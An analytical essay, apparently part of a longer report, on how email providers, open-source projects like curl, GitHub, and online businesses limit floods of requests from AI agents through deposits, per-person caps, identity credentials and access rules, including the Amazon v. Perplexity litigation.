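The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, excluding those to mailing lists. But people often send messages in bursts, and some send far more than average. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the easier puzzle would obstruct 5% of legitimate senders and the harder one 13%. Dwork later agreed that infected computers made the scheme unusable, according to an article on CircleID.

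The software seller doesn't need stolen computers to make a profit. By Laurie and Clayton's figures, a 43-second puzzle adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message, or $10 to the cost of a campaign that makes $800. The puzzle would have to take almost an hour to wipe out that profit, and somebody who sends 60 ordinary emails a day would then need 58 hours of computing a day. A puzzle that deters spam earning a fraction of a cent per message therefore does little to deter a well-targeted sales campaign.

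A test designed for humans would cost the seller more if employees had to complete it. But an agent that can operate a browser may be able to pass the test, and honest senders would still have to complete it by hand.

### A deposit that the recipient can keep

The puzzle requires the same computation from every sender, whether or not the recipient wants the message. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a refundable deposit called an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, and a stranger has to deposit it before the message is delivered. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. Senders on an approved list, such as friends and colleagues, pay nothing.

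As with deposits on job applications, the average cost depends on how often the sender loses the deposit. With a $1 deposit, a sender whose messages are unwelcome 1% of the time pays an average of one cent per message, while one whose messages are unwelcome 95% of the time pays 95 cents. A 95-cent stamp would cost both senders the same amount.

If 95% of the managers kept the deposits, the software seller would lose $9,500, so it wouldn't run the campaign. The campaign would be profitable only if fewer than 8% kept them, so the seller would have to write only to people likely to be interested.

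A deposit can work better than even a perfect filter. Suppose reading a message takes 10 cents' worth of a recipient's time and the sender gains $5. A perfect filter that serves only the recipient would block it. With a $1 deposit, the recipient can read the message, keep the dollar and come out 90 cents ahead, and the sender still gains $4.

Senders need the money in advance, though. A job seeker who writes to 40 managers has to put down $40, even if every manager eventually returns the deposit. Someone with $10 to spare could write to only ten managers at a time.

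### When recipients keep every deposit

Recipients can keep the deposit even when they're glad to get the message. They can also set it too high, because they gain from the payments and don't bear the senders' losses. Loder and colleagues derive the charge that is best for everyone and the one that is best for the recipient.

For example, suppose strangers want to send one person 100 messages, whose values to their senders are spread evenly from $0 to $2. Sending a message costs almost nothing. Reading one costs the recipient, on average, 20 cents more than it is worth to them, regardless of its value to the sender. The recipient keeps every deposit.

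| Deposit | Messages sent | Senders' gain | Recipient's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $100 | −$20 | $80 |
| 20 cents | 90 | $81 | $0 | $81 |
| $1.10 | 45 | $20.25 | $40.50 | $60.75 |

A deposit of 20 cents produces the highest total because it equals the average harm to the recipient. The recipient gains most by charging $1.10, but that makes the total lower than if messages were free. Deposits therefore help most when unwanted messages do a lot of harm, or when something stops recipients from treating their inbox as a source of income.

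Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons recipients might return deposits anyway. Returning one shows the sender that the recipient is interested. A reputation for returning them attracts senders who would gain too little to risk losing the money. A recruiter who can write to only 50 candidates may prefer those with low deposits. People who expect to write to each other again may also find it simpler to stop charging.

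These reasons are stronger for a consultant looking for clients than for a manager who wants fewer emails. They also don't deal with fraud. Somebody could invent 1,000 purchasing managers, give each an inbox and collect $1 from a seller every time the seller's agent wrote to one.

Loder and colleagues mention the possibility of sending forfeited deposits to a charity, which would remove the motive for both overcharging and inventing recipients. The recipient could still punish a nuisance sender, but would no longer receive anything for the time spent reading the message. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a system that ordinary people could trust.

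### Why deposits haven't spread

A recipient who requires a deposit when others don't will lose messages from people who have never heard of the system, and senders have little reason to sign up until many recipients require it. Both sides also need a payment service that works across borders and can handle a dispute over $1 for less than $1. On the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine objected that the system would cost billions of dollars to build and be "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Infected computers would be a problem here too, because a criminal could use them to put down deposits from their owners' accounts.

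In an experiment by Kraut and colleagues (2003), cited by Loder and colleagues, people who had to pay to send email sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. But recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable, so paying may not help an honest stranger get attention.

Filters also left most people with little reason to demand a new payment system, because they never see most of the spam sent to them. If personalised messages from agents get past filters in large numbers, deposits could become more attractive, especially on a network that already holds its members' payment details and can introduce deposits for everyone at once.

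### Bulk-sender rules, paid messages and closed inboxes

Mail providers make careless bulk sending harder without charging for it. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its users to prove which domain the messages come from (the part of the address after the @ sign). Marketing messages must offer one-click unsubscribing, and senders must keep user spam reports below 0.3% of messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft began requiring large senders to authenticate their email in 2025.

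The complaint limit works somewhat like a deposit, because a shop that sends 10,000 messages risks losing access to its real customers if more than 30 people report them. Google has reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, which makes it harder to impersonate a bank. But a seller can authenticate unwanted email as easily as any other email.

Agents can also stay below the bulk threshold. The software seller could register 200 domains and send 40 messages a day from each, 8,000 in total. At $10 a year per domain and 250 working days a year, the domains would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message, as much as the 43-second puzzle would have added. Mailboxes would cost extra, and filters may detect that the domains are related. But recipients may be less likely to report a message that seems to come from a person writing only to them. Providers should therefore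 count complaints across all the domains that one business uses.

Professional networks can set tighter limits because they control both the sender's and the recipient's accounts. On LinkedIn, paying members get a monthly allowance of credits for messages to people they aren't connected to, and LinkedIn returns the credit if the recipient responds within 90 days. A recruiter with 50 credits can send 50 messages if nobody responds, but 125 if 60% of recipients do, because returned credits can be used again. The allowance gives recruiters a reason to write to people who might be interested, and stops the seller from contacting 10,000 managers through one account.

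But declining politely also returns the credit, so recipients who want to penalise a sender must ignore the message. LinkedIn collects the subscription fees either way, and recipients get nothing for the time they spend on unwanted messages.

Some people close their inboxes to strangers or accept messages only after an introduction. This stops the campaign, but also old friends, journalists and students with good questions. Loder and colleagues add that a sender blocked by an approved list has to ask for permission through another channel, often at greater expense. With an agent that expense may be small, in which case the manager who closes an inbox gets more phone calls instead. Someone who occasionally wants to hear from strangers is better off requiring a deposit from them than closing the inbox.

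### Bug reports to a volunteer project

Volunteers who maintain free software have to accept messages from strangers, because strangers find many of the errors. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

The curl project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made it easy to send convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. A few did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people who sent false reports worked badly because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming, so curl ended the payments in January 2026.

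Ending the bounty did not cut the number of reports, although in the model of an overloaded channel, reducing what a sender could gain should work as well as a fee. By April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026. People on more than twenty other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to his email of 24 October 2026. If each takes two hours to check, that is about 20 hours of work a day.

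But Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that bogus reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the several hundred reports of recent months all involved AI. Most were accurate but much too long. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who guessed in the hope of payment, though better AI models could also explain the improvement. Either way, the project now had too many reports that it couldn't responsibly ignore.

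One large batch of reports shows how hard a deposit would be to use here. In November, curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that curl had asked to check its code. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong.

Suppose curl required a $20 deposit for each report. If it kept the money only when there was no bug, reports like these would cost an average of $1.78 each, which would barely reduce their number. If it kept the money whenever there was no vulnerability, the average would be $17.78, but people would lose their deposits for reporting 36 real bugs. A deposit deters unwelcome messages but doesn't give recipients more time to deal with the ones they want.

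In October, curl instead decided that people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of past reports fell below high severity. Each report still takes as much work as before. Attackers also get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, a risk the project accepted only for less serious flaws.

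Refusing the least serious reports wouldn't have worked, because the international system for registering vulnerabilities has an appeals process. If curl rejected a real vulnerability, someone else could register it. Stenberg still plans to reject more reports of problems that wouldn't hurt any actual user, such as those that need a bizarre combination of settings.

### Limits on code contributions

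People also send maintainers proposed code changes. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, these are called pull requests. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and over 90 million a month by mid-2026. Somebody accepted each of these changes, so the growth reflects useful work as well as a heavier load.

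The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) describes how code for Godot, a tool for making video games, became easier to submit while the number of reviewers stayed the same, so the burden fell on them. The foundation adds that reviewers used to put up with tedious work partly because their comments taught newcomers who might become reviewers themselves. If a newcomer only passes the comments to an AI agent, nobody learns from them, and the project may have fewer reviewers later.

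GitHub first let projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from approved collaborators. In June 2026 it added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. An agent's requests count towards its user's cap, drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's announcement quotes three maintainers who welcome the feature, but gives no figures on whether it cut the backlog. By November, projects could also restrict who files bug reports (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

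A cap on open requests adjusts to the reviewers' workload. Suppose the cap is two, which is what curl chose in October. If a review takes five days, a contributor can have 12 requests reviewed a month. If the backlog grows and reviews take 20 days, the contributor can have only three reviewed. A monthly quota wouldn't tighten like this. The contributor can withdraw one request to submit another, but loses the first one's place in the queue.

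The cap applies to each project separately, so one person can still have an agent send two requests to each of 500 projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects. Chiang points out that limits on outsiders don't make the code trustworthy, since the xz and Shai-Hulud attackers released malicious code from accounts that projects already trusted.

Some projects go further and limit who can contribute code. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* mentions Ghostty, which is moving to contributions by invitation, and Vouch, a system in which a trusted maintainer has to vouch for each contributor. It acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects such as tldraw that refuse all outside code and have their own agents write it. This makes sense if maintainers can generate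 the code as easily as outsiders can, because a clear description of the problem is then more useful to them than code they have to check.

Using AI to review contributions can attract more of them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Human contributions got through review faster, but pull requests rose sharply at first and maintainers had more work. Later, people contributed less, while the increase in bot pull requests persisted and those pull requests took longer to review. If projects adopted the tool because they were already getting busier, some of the surge would have happened anyway. But the pattern fits the earlier result that extra reading capacity can draw in enough new requests to use it up.

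Now that contributing takes less effort, curl also gets more help. It merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five of the newcomers had at least ten changes accepted, according to Stenberg's email of 21 November 2026. Stenberg thinks AI gives many newcomers the help and confidence they need. They kept arriving after the project cut the cap to two, and several volunteered to fix bugs other people's AI had found.

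## Identifying the person behind an agent and limiting use per person

GitHub counts an agent's pull requests towards its user's cap, but a user who opens a second account gets a second cap. Limits, lotteries and free allowances all have this weakness if they apply per account rather than per person.

Suppose a channel's staff can read 600 requests a week. A thousand people have one account each, and another person has 2,000 accounts. Everyone sends as many requests as the rules allow.

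| Rule | Requests from the 1,000 people | Requests from the one person | Requests read per honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three per account | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.2 |
| One per account | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Three per person | 3,000 | 3 | 0.6 |

Under either limit per account, the person with 2,000 accounts gets two-thirds of the readings. Tightening the limit reduces traffic but doesn't help honest users, because it cuts their requests in the same proportion as that person's. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many.

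The number of accounts used to be a rough measure of the number of people because opening accounts was tedious. At three minutes each, opening 2,000 accounts by hand would take 100 hours, but an agent can do it overnight.

Limiting use by internet address works no better. Four hundred students in a hall of residence may share one address, and would then share a limit of three requests. Many unrelated users can also appear to come from the same place when their agents run on the developer's computers. But one person can rent thousands of addresses from companies that route traffic through ordinary homes.

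A picture puzzle can at best show that a human was present, not that it was a different human each time, so one person could solve 2,000 puzzles or pay others a few dollars to solve them. A computational puzzle measures only how much computing the sender can afford.

Some channels can already identify the people who use them. A clinic has a patient register, and learner drivers in Great Britain need a provisional licence number to book a test. Job boards, restaurants and ticket sellers deal with strangers, so they need another way to identify people.

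### Official digital identity

The most direct method is a login based on a government identity. The user approves a request in a wallet app on their phone, and the site receives a signed statement of details such as their name and date of birth. The site checks the signature and refuses a second account for the same person. European Union rules adopted in 2024 require member states to offer such wallets by the end of 2026.

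Checking a signature takes very little effort, but the site has to connect to each country's system and protect the personal data it receives. A visa office needs people's names anyway, but a restaurant doesn't, and its customers have good reason not to want a record of every table they tried to book.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a way to count people without giving sites their names. A central issuer checks the identity data in a person's wallet and provides tokens that let the person use at most k identities per site in a given period. If k is one, the person with 2,000 accounts can use only one of them on the site in that period. The site learns that some person vouches for the visitor, but people have to trust the issuer, which can see who they are.

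The proposal excludes residents of countries outside the scheme and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. A migrant looking for a first job could easily be in both groups. A job board that required the wallet would need another way to admit applicants, such as checking their documents at a library or job centre.

### Proving that a person is unique

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't already obtained one from the same issuer, without revealing who they are (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, 2024). The holder appears under a different code at each site, so a job board can count someone's applications but can't match them with the person's restaurant bookings.

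The best-known version is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman. A device called an Orb scans a person's eyes, and the system checks the scan against earlier registrations. If the person is new, they receive a credential in an app, which they can use to prove to a site that they are registered.

This costs the site little, but somebody has to place Orbs near the people who need them. People who live far from an Orb or don't want to give a company a biometric scan are excluded. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans there. A World Foundation engineer interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* says later versions of World's system for agents will also accept evidence such as passports with a chip.

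A site can exclude fewer people by accepting credentials from several issuers. If it accepts five issuers and allows three requests per credential, a person with a credential from each could send 15 requests. That is unfair, but a much smaller problem than 6,000. An operator therefore needs only a low maximum number of requests per person, even if it can't count people exactly.

### Signed declarations by agents

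A declared agent can carry a statement, signed with its user's credential, that authorizes it to act for that person. The statement can limit the agent to a specific task and period, such as booking a medical appointment, and expire on Friday. The channel checks the signature, identifies the person or anonymous code the agent represents, and deducts the request from that person's allowance.

The declaration has to identify the person as well as the software. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, all presenting the same valid credential. If the channel counts requests per person, the copies share one allowance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to the person it serves, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

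Signing a declaration takes little effort once agent developers and channels agree on a format. But declarations can be used to count people only if they rest on an official identity or a personhood credential, so they exclude the people those methods exclude, as well as anyone whose agent doesn't support the format. A thief who copies an agent's signing key can use up its owner's allowance, which is a good reason to make permissions expire quickly.

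The channel should count each request against the allowance of the person it is made for. A daughter who books appointments for herself and both parents needs three allowances, even if she runs one agent. An adviser who files benefit claims for 200 clients needs 200. Otherwise, a limit per person would shut out people who depend on somebody else's help.

### Renting an identity

People can lend or sell their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of systems like World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials, or use automated agents to generate them. *Clear Human Web* cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks, including credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median of $25.

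If renting a credential also cost $25, replacing the 2,000 accounts would cost $50,000, or $8.33 for each of the 6,000 requests. Nobody would pay that to send ordinary job applications. But a reseller who can make $1,200 from four concert tickets would pay $25 for the right to buy them. Venues therefore still need to check names at the entrance, where the person who rented out the credential would have to turn up.

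Someone who rents out their credential gives up part of their allowance at the site where it is used. This matters to a job seeker on a job board, but somebody who never goes to concerts loses nothing by renting out a place in a ticket draw. Theft is worse, because the victim may discover it only when a site turns them away for having used up their allowance. The issuer has to cancel the old credential before providing a new one, or people could get two by falsely reporting a theft.

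### Systems in use in 2026

In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a set of tools that lets people delegate their World ID to agents. A site can confirm that a unique person backs an agent without learning who that person is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

Exa, a company that sells web searches to AI agents, uses it to enforce a limit per person. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the steps:

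1. An agent sends a search request without an account key.
2. Exa's server replies that payment is required and includes a challenge for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs it, and Exa looks up the agent in World's register to get an anonymous code for the person behind it.
4. Exa provides the results free if that person has any of the month's allowance left, and otherwise asks for payment.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month across all their agents, plus another 100 free requests for the contents of web pages. Someone with 2,000 agents still gets only 100 free searches, whereas a limit of 100 per agent would have allowed 200,000. Unregistered agents can pay from the start, so people without a World ID don't get the free allowance but can still use the service.

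World also tested the system by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and that extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. All 500 went to buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain. The test shows that the per-person limit works in a small sale, but it provides little evidence about fraud, since hardly anyone would rent an identity to get a promotional hat.

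Other uses concern trust more than congestion. World has been expanding its ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, as Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, describes fingerprint approval for agents, from the company Token, and signed authorisation, from the company Proof. These products can show that someone approved an action, but limiting use per person also requires knowing whether the same person approved earlier actions.

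### A separate entrance for agents

When an agent uses an ordinary website, it loads pages designed for people, and the operator has to guess which visitors are software. A separate authenticated interface requires agents to identify themselves and returns just the data they request, such as a short list of Saturday tables for two. The operator can allow ten searches an hour per person, charge for more, and block one faulty agent without closing its user's account. Resy banned a diner whose agent searched hundreds of times an hour. With such an interface, it could have slowed the agent down instead.

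Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, announced in July 2025, lets a site owner admit a crawler for free, block it or charge it for each page it fetches. If the owner charges, the crawler's first request returns the price and the code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards reserved in the 1990s and sites rarely used. The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the owner. Crawlers sign their requests so that others can't impersonate them. Cloudflare meant the service mainly for companies that collect web pages for AI, but personal agents could pay in the same way.

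A charge per page doesn't require the operator to count people, because someone with 2,000 accounts pays for every page those accounts fetch. At a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that checks a restaurant's booking page 300 times an hour, day and night, would pay $7.20 a day. Someone who looks 20 times would pay two cents.

But the same charge would add only 5% to the two cents it costs an agent to send a job application. Page charges protect the website's servers, but protecting a recruiter's reading time requires a much higher charge on each application. A site that earns money from repeated checks also has less reason to offer alerts that would replace them.

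Agents will use the separate entrance only if it serves them at least as well as the ordinary website. If an agent gets a worse choice of tables when it declares itself, its developer will make it look like a person using a browser.

### Welcoming agents or banning them

OpenTable, a restaurant booking platform, has connected its service to AI assistants. PYMNTS's *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026) reports the company's claim that these connections brought restaurants 17 times as many seated diners as a year earlier. Without the starting number, we can't easily tell whether this is a lot of diners, and some would have booked another way. People who ask an AI assistant for a restaurant may also have more money to spend. Still, restaurants with empty tables have good reason to want these customers.

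Williams-Sonoma, an American retailer of kitchenware and furniture, took the opposite approach in October 2026. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* reports that its new terms forbid customers to let an agent use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission. Under the terms, customers are also responsible for everything that happens on their accounts. The company does have its own AI assistant, Olive.

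Congestion is an unlikely reason for this ban. A shop can usually order more saucepans, and an agent's order takes the warehouse no more time than a person's. Williams-Sonoma hadn't explained its decision when KQED published its article, but a retailer might worry about fraud or mistaken orders, or want customers to see its own recommendations.

The terms also require automated tools to identify themselves, which makes agents that comply easy to block. A business that wants agents to identify themselves honestly has to offer something in return, even if it is only slower access.

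### Whether a business may refuse a customer's agent

The main American case is between Amazon and Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that from at least November 2024 Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a small number of accounts that it managed. Amazon said this could make it hard for customers to return products. Under that arrangement, a limit per account would also have treated many customers as one. Perplexity agreed to stop, Amazon says, but later released agents that log into customers' own accounts.

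Amazon won a court order against Perplexity's Comet in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers don't contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

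They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). But the decision is narrow. The court didn't rule out other kinds of claims against Perplexity, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

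Amazon has since relied more on contract law and technical blocks. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse's shopping options. It also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Muse may have a weaker defence than Comet under the anti-hacking law, because it runs on a virtual computer instead of the user's own. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't settle that question.

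Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, a commercial complaint that has little to do with overload.

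On the other side, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". Perplexity argues that people have a right to hire help, including software. Civil liberties groups worried about the effect on people who aren't shopping. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief warning that Amazon's reading of computer crime laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

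Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, points out that contract law could expose people to serious legal risk if they visit websites without first checking the terms. He accepts that website operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim too much power.

Goldman compares the case with a 2007 one in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds. A developer that helps its users evade limits may therefore face more legal risk than one whose agent identifies itself and stays within the limits.

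Refusing agents can also protect a large platform from competition. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, write that platforms' decisions to admit or exclude rival agents will affect how concentrated the market becomes and who benefits. Many people find it harder to avoid Amazon than to leave Williams-Sonoma for another kitchenware shop.

Congestion justifies requiring an agent to identify itself and share one allowance with its user, but not refusing an agent that sends no more requests than its user would have sent by hand. A business may have other good reasons to refuse, such as protecting passwords, and should have to state them. A benefit office has less freedom to refuse, because some claimants can't complete a form without software, and rejecting their agent may prevent them from claiming.

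### Problems that remain once everyone is verified

A limit per person can't prevent an overload that comes from real people. Suppose the 1,000 honest users each sent an average of one request every two weeks before they had agents. Staff who can read 600 requests a week could read all 500 that arrived. If every user now has an agent that sends the full allowance of three a week, 3,000 arrive and staff can read only a fifth of them.

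Identifying the person behind each agent also doesn't make requests shorter, and longer submissions are already a common problem for government offices. If the average request takes half an hour to read instead of ten minutes, the same staff can read 200 a week instead of 600. They then read an average of 0.2 requests a week from each honest user, the same as when one person had 2,000 accounts.

Verifying identity also doesn't restore lost information. An employer may know that 300 applications come from 300 different people and still be unable to tell which of them could do the job. If the employer uses a supervised work test to find out, verifying identity can at least confirm that the person who takes the test is the one who turns up for work.
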